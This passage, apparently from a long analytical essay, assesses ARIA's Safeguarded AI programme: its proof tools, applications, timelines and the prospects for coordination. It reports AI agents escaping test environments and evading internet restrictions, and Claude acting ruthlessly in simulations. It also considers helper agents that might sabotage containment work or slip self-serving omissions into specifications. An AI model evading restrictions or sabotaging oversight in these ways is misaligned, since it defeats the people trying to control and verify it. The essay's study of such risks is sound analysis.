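Some safe systems fail the check, however. If 0.2 becomes 0.3 and the second device pushes against the first, so that x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) − y(t), any disturbance dies away. But the first engineer needs the limit on y to be at most 0.5 times the limit on x, and the second needs it to be at least 0.6 times the limit on x, so no pair of limits satisfies both. The check fails because limits on size ignore the direction of a push. This matters for power grids, which are stable largely because their parts push back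 against disturbances. The engineers would have to find a subtler certificate or analyse the two devices together.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is decades old. Capucci and Myers add a single algebra that covers ordinary machines, machines with random behaviour, and systems described by differential equations. For differential equations, the certificates are Lyapunov functions, which show that limited disturbances have limited effects. Another rule lets an engineer certify a simplified model and carry the certificate over to the detailed system, as long as the simplification correctly tracks what the system does. A language for joining up models from several sciences needs rules of this kind. However, Capucci and Myers concentrate on the algebra and leave practical implementations to future work, so the paper advances the theory but is not yet evidence that anyone can certify a grid.

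The main piece of software is Kolm, a cross between a proof assistant and a database. Dalrymple described it to The Cognitive Revolution as "very, very early", with code on GitHub. He expects large proofs to come from huge numbers of AI agents working together rather than from one brilliant system. Kolm is therefore meant to let many agents build a proof at the same time and to check it as it grows. If an agent changes one lemma out of ten thousand, the others shouldn't have to wait while a computer rechecks the whole proof.

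The plan is also to connect Kolm with Lean, a proof assistant popular among mathematicians. Lean's users could use Kolm to help with a proof, and Kolm would accept proofs that Lean had already checked. Those proofs would give Kolm a large stock of mathematics to start with, but Kolm would then rely on Lean's checker, and a flaw in it could let a false theorem into Kolm.

Dalrymple said that world modelling had nothing yet for outsiders to try, and that programmers would put the theory into code in 2027. Most of the money for software also came late. ARIA opened its £14.2m call for infrastructure and interfaces in February 2025 and expected to fund three to six teams, so it is too early to blame those teams for the lack of a finished toolkit.

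### Applications: what one team learned from 80 interviews

The first phase of the original applications strand funded nine teams, two of them led by the University of Oxford, to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA has publicised one of them, SAILS, at some length. Led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, the team studies how AI could make the supply of medicines cheaper and more reliable. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA, the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

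None of this work guarantees anything about a working supply chain, and HASH doesn't claim it does. HASH writes that it is "excited about extending" its tools so that they can provide probabilistic proofs of safety. It has separately released two of those tools, a database engine and a query language, for storing and querying information about how things are connected and how those connections change over time. HASH says they come from a line of work it has pursued for years, so they are only partly a result of the programme. They are useful for organising a world model, but they don't prove anything about it.

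A guarantee for this industry might be that, if at most two factories stop production, the chance of any hospital running out of a certain antibiotic within 90 days is below one in a thousand. Interviews can establish which factories supply which warehouses, how long a replacement batch takes, and which delays people worry about. They are much less useful for estimating the chance that several factories stop together, because most interviewees will have seen that once or never. The team would need either records of past disruptions or a model that allows for every plausible combination of stoppages, and if it used the model, it would have to check whether the resulting bound was still useful.

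ARIA reports no quantitative guarantee on a real system from the other eight teams either. The first phase was for groundwork, so the lack of one is weak evidence about the teams' competence. They can finish their projects, and ARIA has said it may extend a few that have made exceptional progress. But without the second phase, the strand has models of several industries and no plans to test them.

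Some observers had expected faster results. A tiny play-money prediction market, *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?*, at one point put the chance at 66 per cent. The market had too few traders for that figure to mean much, but it had a good definition of real-world deployment, which was quality assurance "in an actual industry with actual customers". No result ARIA has announced would meet that definition.

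### Cybersecurity: eight projects and no results yet

ARIA's first call for application proposals left out verified software. According to the call, which Dougherty quotes, the AI community already thought such work possible and valuable, whereas ARIA exists to change people's minds about what is possible. Verified software and hardware are now the programme's main application, so success there will be weaker evidence for the original thesis. To meet ARIA's earlier standard, the teams will have to do more than verify another small program.

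ARIA does ask for more in its new call. It wants security-critical components good enough for everyday use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, and it wants AI to make proofs possible that would otherwise be out of reach. Applicants have to say which attacks they are defending against and what they assume. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. The design resembles the DARPA drone experiments. Kathleen Fisher, who co-wrote the account of those experiments, is now ARIA's chief executive. Innovate UK Business Connect lists the awards as £2.5m to £3.5m for each team of builders and £2m to £3m for the attackers.

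In November 2026 the programme page described the eight projects only as a group and gave no results, as expected given that applications had closed on 1 July. The projects' average award is near the lower end of the range for builders. If the teams start around the end of 2026, they will have time for about six cycles before the programme ends.

The page names two targets, Android code and the containment of AI agents, which are hard in different ways. An Android component is already in use, so a team can compare the verified version with the old one. But its developers keep changing it, and somebody has to repair the proof each time. Containing AI agents fits the programme's original purpose better, and the code that isolates them is ordinary software that people know how to verify. But the agents also need a way to do useful work outside the container, so the specification has to define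 which messages may pass.

The timetable is also a problem, because Dalrymple expects the programme's modelling tools to become useful at the end of 2027, when the cybersecurity teams will be finishing. The teams will have to do most of their work with existing proof assistants and whatever parts of the new toolkit are ready. They may well produce excellent verified software without providing much evidence about the theory on which ARIA spent its first two years.

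### What would count as success by the end of 2027?

Safeguarded AI has published theorems and some code, so "vaporware" is now too harsh a word for it. But Hatfield-Dodds had already said that papers would not count as an answer, and he has still not seen the demonstration he asked for, in simulation or in use. No project has addressed his more serious charge either, that a model wide enough to be sound will be too vague to prove anything useful. Addressing that charge would require a certified model of a complicated physical system.

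ARIA now aims to demonstrate the toolkit in "one or several" critical domains, and the domains it lists include secure software. A good result in cybersecurity would therefore meet the revised goal, even if nobody had certified a grid controller.

The most convincing result would be a verified component in a product used outside the programme, with a public specification and list of assumptions. The red team should attack the old, unverified version for just as long, because a component that survives eight weeks of attacks might have survived without a proof. Suppose the attackers can break three in four unverified components but only one in ten verified ones. Of eight verified components, about two would survive if the proofs were worthless and about seven if they worked as hoped. A successful attack through a stolen password or a hardware fault would show that the assumptions were too generous.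 If the attackers broke a property that a team claimed to have proved, without violating any of the assumptions, that would be much worse, because the verification itself would be faulty.

ARIA should also test what its toolkit contributes. It could have one AI model write the same proofs twice, first with Lean or Isabelle alone and then with the toolkit, and compare the costs and the share of tasks completed. Without this comparison, good results in 2027 might show only that commercial models had improved. Measuring how long a team takes to repair a proof after an ordinary software update would be equally useful. If repairs take a few hours, companies could keep verified code up to date, but if they take several months, companies will probably abandon the proofs.

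The original bet still needs the physical test suggested earlier, a count of how often a real grid leaves the range its model allows. This could be fairly cheap if the certified controller only advised the operators of a small network. If a year of hourly readings all stayed within the range, the chance of a reading outside it in any given hour would be at most about one in 3,000, with 95 per cent confidence, assuming the hours were independent. Neighbouring hours aren't independent, so the real limit would be weaker. The test wouldn't establish a guarantee of one in ten thousand, but it would give the programme's first published measurement of how well a world model matches a real system.

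The programme will have done badly if it ends with a long theory document, a proof database that only its authors use, and proofs of properties that existing tools could already check. Hatfield-Dodds's word would then fit Safeguarded AI much better than it did in early 2025, because ARIA would have spent the money and run out of time.

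## Has AI advanced too fast for the programme to matter?

Safeguarded AI could deliver everything it has planned by the end of 2027 and still be too late, because the original bet required the tools to exist before dangerous AI was widespread. The work also depends on AI, because people write world models and specifications slowly and could take decades to finish the job alone. But an AI that can formalise large parts of science and engineering may already be capable of the harm that gatekeepers are supposed to prevent.

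### Does useful help come before the danger?

Dickson accepts that AI is getting better at proving theorems. But he thinks the hardest work is the modelling and specification that come first, and he sees much less sign that AI will transform those. He thinks even AI as good as a human expert wouldn't be enough, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and proof systems, and are still far from what the method needs. He therefore expects major help only from superintelligence, and in a passage quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* he says this would be "too late".

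Dickson's argument from hours is weaker than it looks. If experts have spent ten million hours on a field over 30 years, a thousand times as many AI experts could put in the same hours in 11 days. Whether that helps depends on what limited the human experts' progress. In biology the limit is often experiments, and adding researchers doesn't make cells grow faster. For a power grid, engineers already know how transformers and relays behave, and much of the missing work is writing this down in one formal language and checking it. The argument is therefore strong for DNA screening but fairly weak for most of the demonstrations Dalrymple proposed to ARIA.

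Ammann agrees that people would have to produce formal models much faster than they ever have. She expects AI assistants to make this possible, as coding assistants already speed up programming. An assistant would draft part of a model on request, suggest changes, and check both models and specifications for flaws. She would train narrow systems for the job and have people audit the result, because an AI that wrote the whole model could introduce errors by accident or on purpose. Her early evidence is WorldCoder, a research system that writes a program describing the environment it acts in, though modelling a national grid would be much harder.

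She also doubts that AI of this kind implies a sudden leap to superintelligence, because its skills resemble those of existing programming assistants. For software, she has been right so far that such AI would arrive before superintelligence. In 2026, commercial agents helped two researchers verify a small operating system.

But she also specifies in her essay that the method is for AI systems that could greatly increase the damage rogue actors do but can't yet discover new physics by computation alone. The tools have to be ready by about the time such systems appear, so AI's help has to come early enough for people to finish the work by then.

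### Five years or thirty?

In 2022, Dalrymple estimated that the project would take five to ten years, which would mean finishing between 2027 and 2032. He told The Cognitive Revolution that many people thought this was absurdly short. Leahy's estimate of 30 to 60 years would mean finishing between 2052 and 2082, and by Dalrymple's account, Leahy called the project hopeless.

Leahy and Dalrymple may have disagreed less about the amount of work than about how much AI would speed it up. Suppose the work would take 30 years at the pace of 2022, but AI doubles that pace every year. Researchers would do one year's worth in the first year, then two, four, eight and sixteen, for a total of 31 years' worth after five years. Real research wouldn't accelerate so smoothly, and some of it, such as running a controller on a real grid for a year, can't be sped up. Still, a person could accept both Leahy's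 estimate of the labour and Dalrymple's estimate of the date.

On the same numbers, the dilemma is hard to escape. More than half of the work gets done in the fifth year, when AI has made researchers 16 times as fast. AI that speeds up formal modelling this much will probably speed up cyberattacks similarly. If the danger begins when the speed-up reaches eight times, only three years will have passed, and only seven of the 30 years' worth of work will be done.

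Faster AI progress makes this worse. If the speed of research doubles every six months, researchers finish in about three years instead of five. However, the danger begins at the eightfold speed-up, which now arrives after 18 months. By then they have done only three and a half years' worth of work, so less of the project is complete than it would be with slower progress.

This argument assumes that AI becomes useful and dangerous at the same rate, and Ammann disputes this. If AI became good at formal modelling a few years before it became good at attacks, most of the problem would disappear. Settling the theory and building the software early would also help, because less work would remain when capable AI arrives. This is a good reason for ARIA to have begun with theory.

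### How fast has AI moved?

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, asks how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that an AI completes about half the time. It calls this length the AI's *time horizon*. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon is 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The growth looks faster when one leaves out the earlier years:

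| Models included | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

These figures are rough. The likely range for Opus 4.5 is about 3 to 12 hours. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The results also depend on which tasks METR chooses. When it changed the mix, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is updated as new models come out, records that METR corrected a measurement mistake in March 2026. In May METR added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks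 that long.

Dalrymple wasn't the only one surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that forecasts only a month old already feel "much too conservative". The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. Proof-writing is similar, because a checker either accepts or rejects a proof, and so is much of hacking. Modelling a power grid is different, because no automatic score reveals that the model is missing a relay. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks. METR's curve is therefore better evidence about how quickly proofs get easier to produce and attackers get stronger than about how soon AI can help with world models.

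### The call that ARIA stopped

ARIA opened the main call for its £18m machine-learning organisation on 25 June 2025, after paying a handful of teams to prepare proposals. Applicants had until 1 October to submit up to 50 pages and show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6m if ARIA chose them. The winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA anticipated what went wrong when it asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over those two years, taking into account the general progress of AI.

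Dalrymple came to believe that general progress would account for most of the improvement. He told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He stressed that he was reacting to a trend over four or five models, not to a single one. METR's later revision made the recent trend even steeper, though partly because METR had changed the tasks.

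Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team. It hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the process so late. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple soon agreed, and so did the chief executive. If the published deadline still applied, this happened around September, about two months before ARIA publicly explained the change on 28 November.

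His reason was that a dedicated team had become much less valuable, because he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive "by default". A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the team had trained an AI to handle formal modelling tasks three times as long as those commercial models could manage. If commercial models improved on those tasks at the rate of METR's post-2023 trend, they would catch up in about seven months.

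But he said "many" of the abilities, not all. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve at code, which also helps with proofs about code, but they have less reason to improve at writing auditable models of supply chains. Dickson doubted AI would do this modelling in time, and the cancelled organisation might have shown whether a specialist team could do better. Outsiders also can't tell how far Dalrymple's low expectations reflected the applicants rather than the pace of AI. He had not seen the final proposals, but ARIA had been funding teams to write them.

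### What did the £18m buy?

In her revised thesis, Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18m to tooling to increase the scope of the work and the speed of delivery. That is more than the £14.2m ARIA had set aside for the toolkit's software and interfaces, so it could more than double that effort. The scope has clearly grown, since the toolkit was originally for controllers of physical systems and Dalrymple now wants it to cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents and informal knowledge.

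There is less evidence that the programme has sped up. Under ARIA's June 2025 call, the theorists were to deliver a full specification of the modelling language in September 2026, and the programmers were to finish in August or September 2027. The dates Dalrymple gave in 2026 for the theory document and the first useful tools were no earlier. The extra money may have prevented delays or paid for the wider scope within the same period, but ARIA has not announced an earlier date.

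Cancelling the organisation also left nobody assigned to two jobs. Under the original timetable, it was to approve the toolkit's requirements in May 2026, as the main user, and to maintain the code after the programmers finished. The revised thesis lists maintenance among the problems ARIA still has to solve. The cybersecurity teams will have to take over as the main user, because a toolkit without a committed user can easily end up satisfying only its designers.

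Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will also use the toolkit. They need hard new tasks to train their models on, and he thinks a proof checker gives a training signal that is much harder to cheat than tests. Models trained this way would get better at writing proofs, which would make the toolkit more useful. It's an attractive idea, but if the tools are ready only at the end of 2027, this cycle can hardly begin before the programme ends.

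### Were the sceptics right about timing?

Dalrymple now gives this objection a good deal of support. In 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that his original range of 2027 to 2032 seems too late. He said the work would have to be ready already to serve as a strategy for avoiding the deployment of an extremely dangerous superintelligence. He also thinks it is too late to prevent rogue AI from appearing. In November 2025, ARIA had said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged and that only the path had changed. Dalrymple's later statement goes further, because it implies that the safeguards would arrive too late to do what he designed them to do.

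ARIA's explanation for dropping the second phase of physical applications supports the same conclusion. That phase was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says the pace of progress has falsified. By ARIA's account, then, the danger arrived while the modelling tools were still mostly theory. Ammann was right that useful AI would come before superintelligence, but it didn't come early enough for the original plan.

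This defeats the fourth premise of the original bet, but it doesn't confirm everything the critics said. Leahy doubted that the work could be done in a decade, and nobody will know whether he was right until at least 2032. Dalrymple maintains that the work is on schedule, but he was wrong about how long he had. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds mainly doubted that anyone could write sound and useful models and specifications, whereas ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason for changing course. In explaining the change, ARIA didn't say that modelling had proved impossible, but by moving to software, where models are easier, it has put off finding out whether it is.

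A reader quoted in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought most of the agenda would need AI so good that the plan would be irrelevant, but that the part about securing software was worth saving. ARIA later made much the same choice. Another participant, who works on guaranteed safe AI, called the approach "antifragile to next year's language models", meaning that it gains from their improvement. The recent results on software proofs support this claim.

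The two views are compatible because they concern different goals. Faster AI makes proofs easier to produce, which helps anyone who wants more verified software. It also leaves less time for the programme's original plan, which had to be complete by a deadline because a gatekeeper does little good if dangerous models are already running outside it.

The revised bet has no single deadline. In November 2025 Dalrymple's favoured first project was a formally verified firewall for links that cross the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for these links, but many are now exposed to attack. The firewall would help as soon as one operator installed it, even if others waited. Dalrymple also chose information technology because teams learn from their mistakes faster there than in physical industries.

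Delay is still harmful, since attackers get better AI too. If operators need five years to approve and install a verified product, making proofs easier to produce won't save them much time. Some readers of Ammann's essay also questioned whether better software security counts as AI safety work. One reader replied that AI companies are nowhere near able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so a well-behaved AI could end up serving someone else's purposes. That is a good reason to value the revised programme, but it is more modest than Dalrymple's original one.

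### Will the helpers stay cooperative?

The revised thesis faces a different form of the timing dilemma. The programme needs AI agents that are strong enough to do most of the work and that keep doing what people ask. Ammann assumes that nobody will have to trust them blindly, but she writes that how much they can help depends on their alignment and reliability. She therefore leaves open whether frontier models will stay steerable until 2030, and she plans to track how well alignment methods keep working as AI gets stronger or changes in kind.

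A proof checker deals with only part of this problem. It rejects an invalid proof from a hostile agent, but it can't make the agent look for a valid one. An agent might work well on harmless components and fail on those that would restrict AI. It might also help write a specification with an omission that benefits the agent, and the checker would then accept a valid proof of the wrong property. People would have to notice these problems while agents produced far more material than anyone could read. The year 2030 matters because Ammann expects the most important uses to come after the programme ends in 2027, when others build on the toolkit.

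Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from over 70 per cent in 2022 to under 5 per cent, according to The Cognitive Revolution. He expects there to be many well-intentioned AIs, which could use formal tools to prove things to one another and defend people against rogue ones. His confidence comes largely from long conversations with successive models. He admits that he can't pass this evidence on to others, so it's a weak basis for a public programme. The escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are a further reason for Ammann to keep the question open.

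If the models stay steerable, they will be able to do much of the revised programme's work and its products will be useful, though people will need protection from AI less urgently than Dalrymple once feared. If the models don't stay steerable, the need will be greater, but ARIA will have lost much of the help it relies on. The original design was supposed to avoid this dependence by keeping untrusted AI in a container and accepting only work that people could check. Those containers and specifications would be most valuable if the models stopped being steerable, and ARIA would have to finish them before that happened.

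## Would companies and governments adopt a gatekeeper that worked?

Even a gatekeeper that worked and arrived in time would not protect anyone from an AI whose owner ran it without one. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed international coordination, in which everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would use his method or an equivalent. He hoped demonstrations would lead to this by showing that safety was affordable. By 2026, neither he nor ARIA was counting on such coordination.

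Some buyers are more likely than others to adopt a gatekeeper. A grid operator can't hand its controls to a neural network that nobody understands, so a safety certificate would let it use AI where it currently can't. Ammann makes this commercial case in the revised thesis, arguing that without better verification, society suffers security failures and also misses out on useful AI that organisations don't dare to adopt. The original bet also needed the agreement of companies that sell general chatbots, which have less reason to adopt a gatekeeper because they already have customers and it would mostly limit what they could sell them.

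### Can verified tools compete?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for general AI. He expects machine learning to stay ahead at what it does best, in which case companies would keep using large models for those tasks, with or without a gatekeeper.

Max Tegmark has suggested a way round this in a talk that is also called *Provably Safe AI*. Machine learning is good at discovering how to do a task, he says, but nobody has to run the finished network. A second AI could extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can check. His group trained a small network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned the result into a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training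 data.

Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact method, but there may be no comparably short program for recognising a pedestrian in the rain. Dalrymple's design allows small neural networks in the finished product, so it is less restrictive than Hatfield-Dodds implies, but some of the most valuable uses of AI need a large model to run each time they are used.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that only proof can guarantee safe, controlled general AI. Even if they are right, a company could still do without the guarantee. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, his essay with Goldhaber, Omohundro answers that an AI that can't prove its proposed program safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter replied that this rule would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it covered every potentially dangerous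 use, even after a massive effort to improve verification.

Tegmark wants governments to solve the problem by banning general AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as they ban medicines whose makers can't say how many patients will suffer side effects. A ban would impose the same costs on every seller in a country, so careful sellers wouldn't lose business there to careless ones, but it wouldn't apply in other countries. Regulators also approve medicines based on clinical trials, which are a form of testing. The comparison therefore supports requiring numbers, but a regulator might accept numbers from good tests without asking for a proof.

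Costs might also fall, because engineers can reuse a world model and a specification for many AI systems, as Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out. If a grid model costs £40m and serves 20 controllers, the cost is £2m per controller. This helps only in industries where somebody can write the model. Dalrymple guesses that tasks with unique, specifiable answers account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP, which implies that most customers would still want AI for something else.

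### A loop turns a tool into an agent

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks *tool AI*, which makes things or answers questions but doesn't act by itself, is an unstable idea. As soon as a company releases a tool, someone can ask it for the best action to take, written as a series of commands for a robot. A few lines of code can then turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly carrying out the commands, reporting the result to the tool and asking for the next action.

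He is right about any general tool that people can question freely. But the products that Safeguarded AI would release are much narrower. A verified encryption library can't recommend actions, however often a program calls it. A grid controller is already an agent running in a loop, and its certificate covers what it does there. Someone could turn the general AI that designs these products into an agent by running it in a loop, but under the original plan that AI stays in a container. The remaining question is whether everyone who owns such an AI would keep it contained, since a single owner who didn't could be enough to cause a disaster.

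Omohundro proposes controlling the hardware that AI runs on. He argues that once people have proved this hardware secure, they can set hard limits on how much computing power an AI gets and whether it can copy itself. He and Goldhaber imagine graphics processors that run only approved models, so a loop built around an unapproved model would not run. The reply is coherent, but it does not cover the chips already in data centres. It also requires chipmakers and governments to agree on which models to approve, so it presupposes much of the international agreement that the demonstrations were meant to produce.

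### Proofs for parties who distrust each other

Ammann thinks proofs could make such an agreement easier to reach. A proof lets one party check another's claim without trusting that party, for example a claim that a data centre used no more than a certain amount of computation to train a model. Each side can write its own checker, which can be short. Tegmark mentions one that takes 350 lines of Python.

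A *zero-knowledge proof* may even let the party under inspection keep its secrets. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty right answers therefore convince him, but he doesn't learn which ball is red. Cryptographers have similar methods for calculations, so a company could in principle prove that it kept to a limit without revealing its model or data.

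Ammann contrasts this with evaluations and red-teaming. If a company reports that its model passed some tests, a suspicious government has to trust the company or demand a lot of commercially and strategically sensitive information. This contrast is her best argument for the coordination premise, and it applies to both ARIA's programme and other proof-based approaches.

However, a proof covers only what the parties submit to the checker. In the revised thesis, Ammann lists Dickson's question of whether the proof describes the actual machine as a problem that still needs work. A proof about one data centre also can't show that there isn't a second. A nuclear test shakes the ground and leaves traces in the air, but a country could, as Dalrymple points out, hide a data centre under a mountain without anyone knowing what it was running.

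### Why Dalrymple gave up on a joint slowdown

ARIA gave up the premise in stages. When it dropped the second phase of physical applications, it conceded that "high-risk dual-use AI" (AI with both civilian and harmful uses) was becoming openly available after all. A medicine supplier might still want a gatekeeper. But people who intend harm will use AI without one if they can get it, so offering a safer version alongside does little to protect the public.

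In May 2026, Ammann said that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple gave a more detailed argument, telling The Cognitive Revolution that China's attempt to make its own advanced chips "completely ruins game theory", whether or not the attempt succeeds.

The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early in 2025. According to two anonymous sources, the machine produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML needed 18 years to go from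 a prototype to commercial chips, but it had no existing machine to copy.

As long as China depends on foreign chips, other countries can punish a broken agreement by cutting off the supply. If Chinese leaders expect to be self-sufficient by 2030, that threat weakens well before the end of a ten-year period of restraint, like the one in the original thesis's worked example. This would matter less for a two-year slowdown. Agreement is also possible between self-sufficient countries. The United States and the Soviet Union could each build missiles on their own and still signed treaties to limit them, but they could count each other's missiles.

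ARIA announced the change of course three weeks before Reuters published its report, and attributed it to the speed of AI progress. So the report can't explain that decision, although it may explain why Dalrymple later gave up on coordination altogether.

His other reason is that AI now seems less dangerous to its owners. Let r be a government's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if everyone races, and s the chance if everyone holds back. Let c be the extra risk that a rival secretly breaks the agreement and gains a decisive lead. A government that fears defeat as much as catastrophe, and ignores the profits from racing, prefers the agreement if

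s + c < r.

If r is 70 per cent, close to Dalrymple's estimate in 2022, and s is 10 per cent, the agreement is worth having as long as c is below 60 per cent. If r is 5 per cent, close to his present estimate, and s is 1 per cent, c has to be below 4 per cent. Chinese chips increase c, and optimism about AI reduces r. Ammann's proofs would reduce c, but hidden data centres limit how much they could reduce it.

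The optimism matters more in this example than the chips do. Dalrymple says agreement would be very easy if everyone believed the risk was 50 per cent or more, and that a big enough warning could still change minds if it showed something other than human misuse. He also thinks the United States and China could agree on narrower rules. Both might stop offering their strongest models for download and provide them only behind *classifiers*, programs that block dangerous requests and so act as a kind of gatekeeper, though without a proof.

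### Did the autumn of 2026 prove him wrong?

Dalrymple said all this before September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies began to call for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent evaded its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India.

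This counts against Dalrymple's view that the companies see no advantage in slowing down. Governments have behaved more as he expected. Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. After he met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Talks about incidents could lead to the narrower rules that Dalrymple favours, but they fall far short of a joint slowdown.

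These events did little to bring a gatekeeper closer to adoption. Amodei's plan relies on evaluators, and the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September relies on internal controls and outside auditors. Goldhaber and Omohundro predicted in 2024 that people would demand protection only after AI had done harm, and advised their colleagues to have small verified systems ready to show officials when that happened. The demand came in 2026, but ARIA had no gatekeeper to show. Demonstrations might have persuaded officials to consider one that autumn, so the failure to agree on a gatekeeper is only weak evidence that demonstrations could never have worked.

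### Resilience without a treaty

Ammann now wants the programme to improve *societal resilience*, a society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. AI agents would write verified versions of widely used software and owners would install them, neither of which needs a treaty to begin. Criminals, hostile states and rogue AI would then find fewer flaws to exploit.

She had already made part of the case in her 2025 essay. An AI that searches for bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders. A proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind doesn't help attackers, so verified software might end the continual contest between the two sides. Dalrymple likewise considers cyberattacks unusually easy to defend against in principle. He would rely on masks, and on buildings that keep out contaminated air, to defend against engineered diseases.

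This plan needs buyers instead of treaties, which is an improvement, but buyers can be slow too. One commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay accepted that AI would do most of the proving but worried about the people who would have to change their habits and replace old equipment. Omohundro answered that programmers could ask AI for verification instead of learning to do it themselves, but he suspected that big changes would come only after disasters. A water company also pays the whole cost of safer software, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and neighbours. Even if the company verifies most of the ways into its network, an attacker can still use the others.

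Resilience is a more modest aim than the original one, because it accepts that dangerous AI will be at large. It is also much better suited to a British agency with £59m, which can pay for verified software but can't make foreign companies use a gatekeeper.

### Dalrymple's coalition of aligned AIs

Dalrymple has a more ambitious replacement in mind, in which *aligned* AIs, meaning those whose goals are good for people, form a coalition against rogue ones. Members could use formal tools to prove to each other that software does what its author claims.

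His optimism is recent. AlphaGo Zero, which became better at Go than its predecessor without studying human games, had convinced him that an AI could become very capable without absorbing human values. He questioned each new language model for signs of wisdom and was disappointed until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 began to give answers he thought wise. He also cites experiments in which models trained to write insecure code started to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training in one virtue should strengthen the others, and a badly trained model should be noticeable. He expects companies to correct such models because misbehaving products don't sell.

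The experiments are evidence that some kinds of bad behaviour occur together. They don't rule out a capable model hiding its aims, and a model that hid them well would also seem wise in conversation. Dalrymple himself considers Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps backwards. The interviewer also pointed out that Anthropic's Claude, widely thought to be well behaved, acted ruthlessly in business simulations. Dalrymple blames training that taught Claude to treat tests as games, but says he can't prove it. He also says listeners shouldn't change their minds because of his conviction, since they haven't had the conversations that convinced him.

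Dalrymple proposes the coalition as a way to use models that are only mostly reliable. Suppose 20 AIs work together and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against the group on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that 11 or more turn on the same day is below one in 10²⁷. But if a shared flaw affects most of them on one day in 10,000, the chance of a hostile majority at some point in a year is about 3.6 per cent. Dalrymple therefore wants members with different instructions and, ideally, from different developers. A majority vote also can't stop a single member that can do irreversible harm alone.

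Proofs would help the coalition's members cooperate, but the coalition would need some other way to judge which AIs are good, because a rogue AI can also write a correct program and attach a valid proof. Dalrymple also admits that he hasn't fully worked out how the coalition would start. His best guess is that it would form on a successor to Moltbook, a site where people's AI agents could meet. Many owners withdrew their agents from Moltbook because they gained nothing from the site. He imagines a version where agents earn money by writing business software and spend part of their time on public goods, such as verified operating systems.

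None of this is ARIA's stated position. In the revised thesis, ARIA also expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the toolkit, but under human direction. The same tools could serve either plan. A verified firewall would be just as useful if Dalrymple were wrong about the character of AI, and people would need it more.

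## Does the programme take money and people from empirical safety work?

A verified firewall can be useful and still be a poor use of people's time if those who built it would otherwise have been making AI models safer. Empirical safety work, in which researchers test and train existing models and study how they work inside, also needs money and skilled people. The objection that Safeguarded AI takes these away combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

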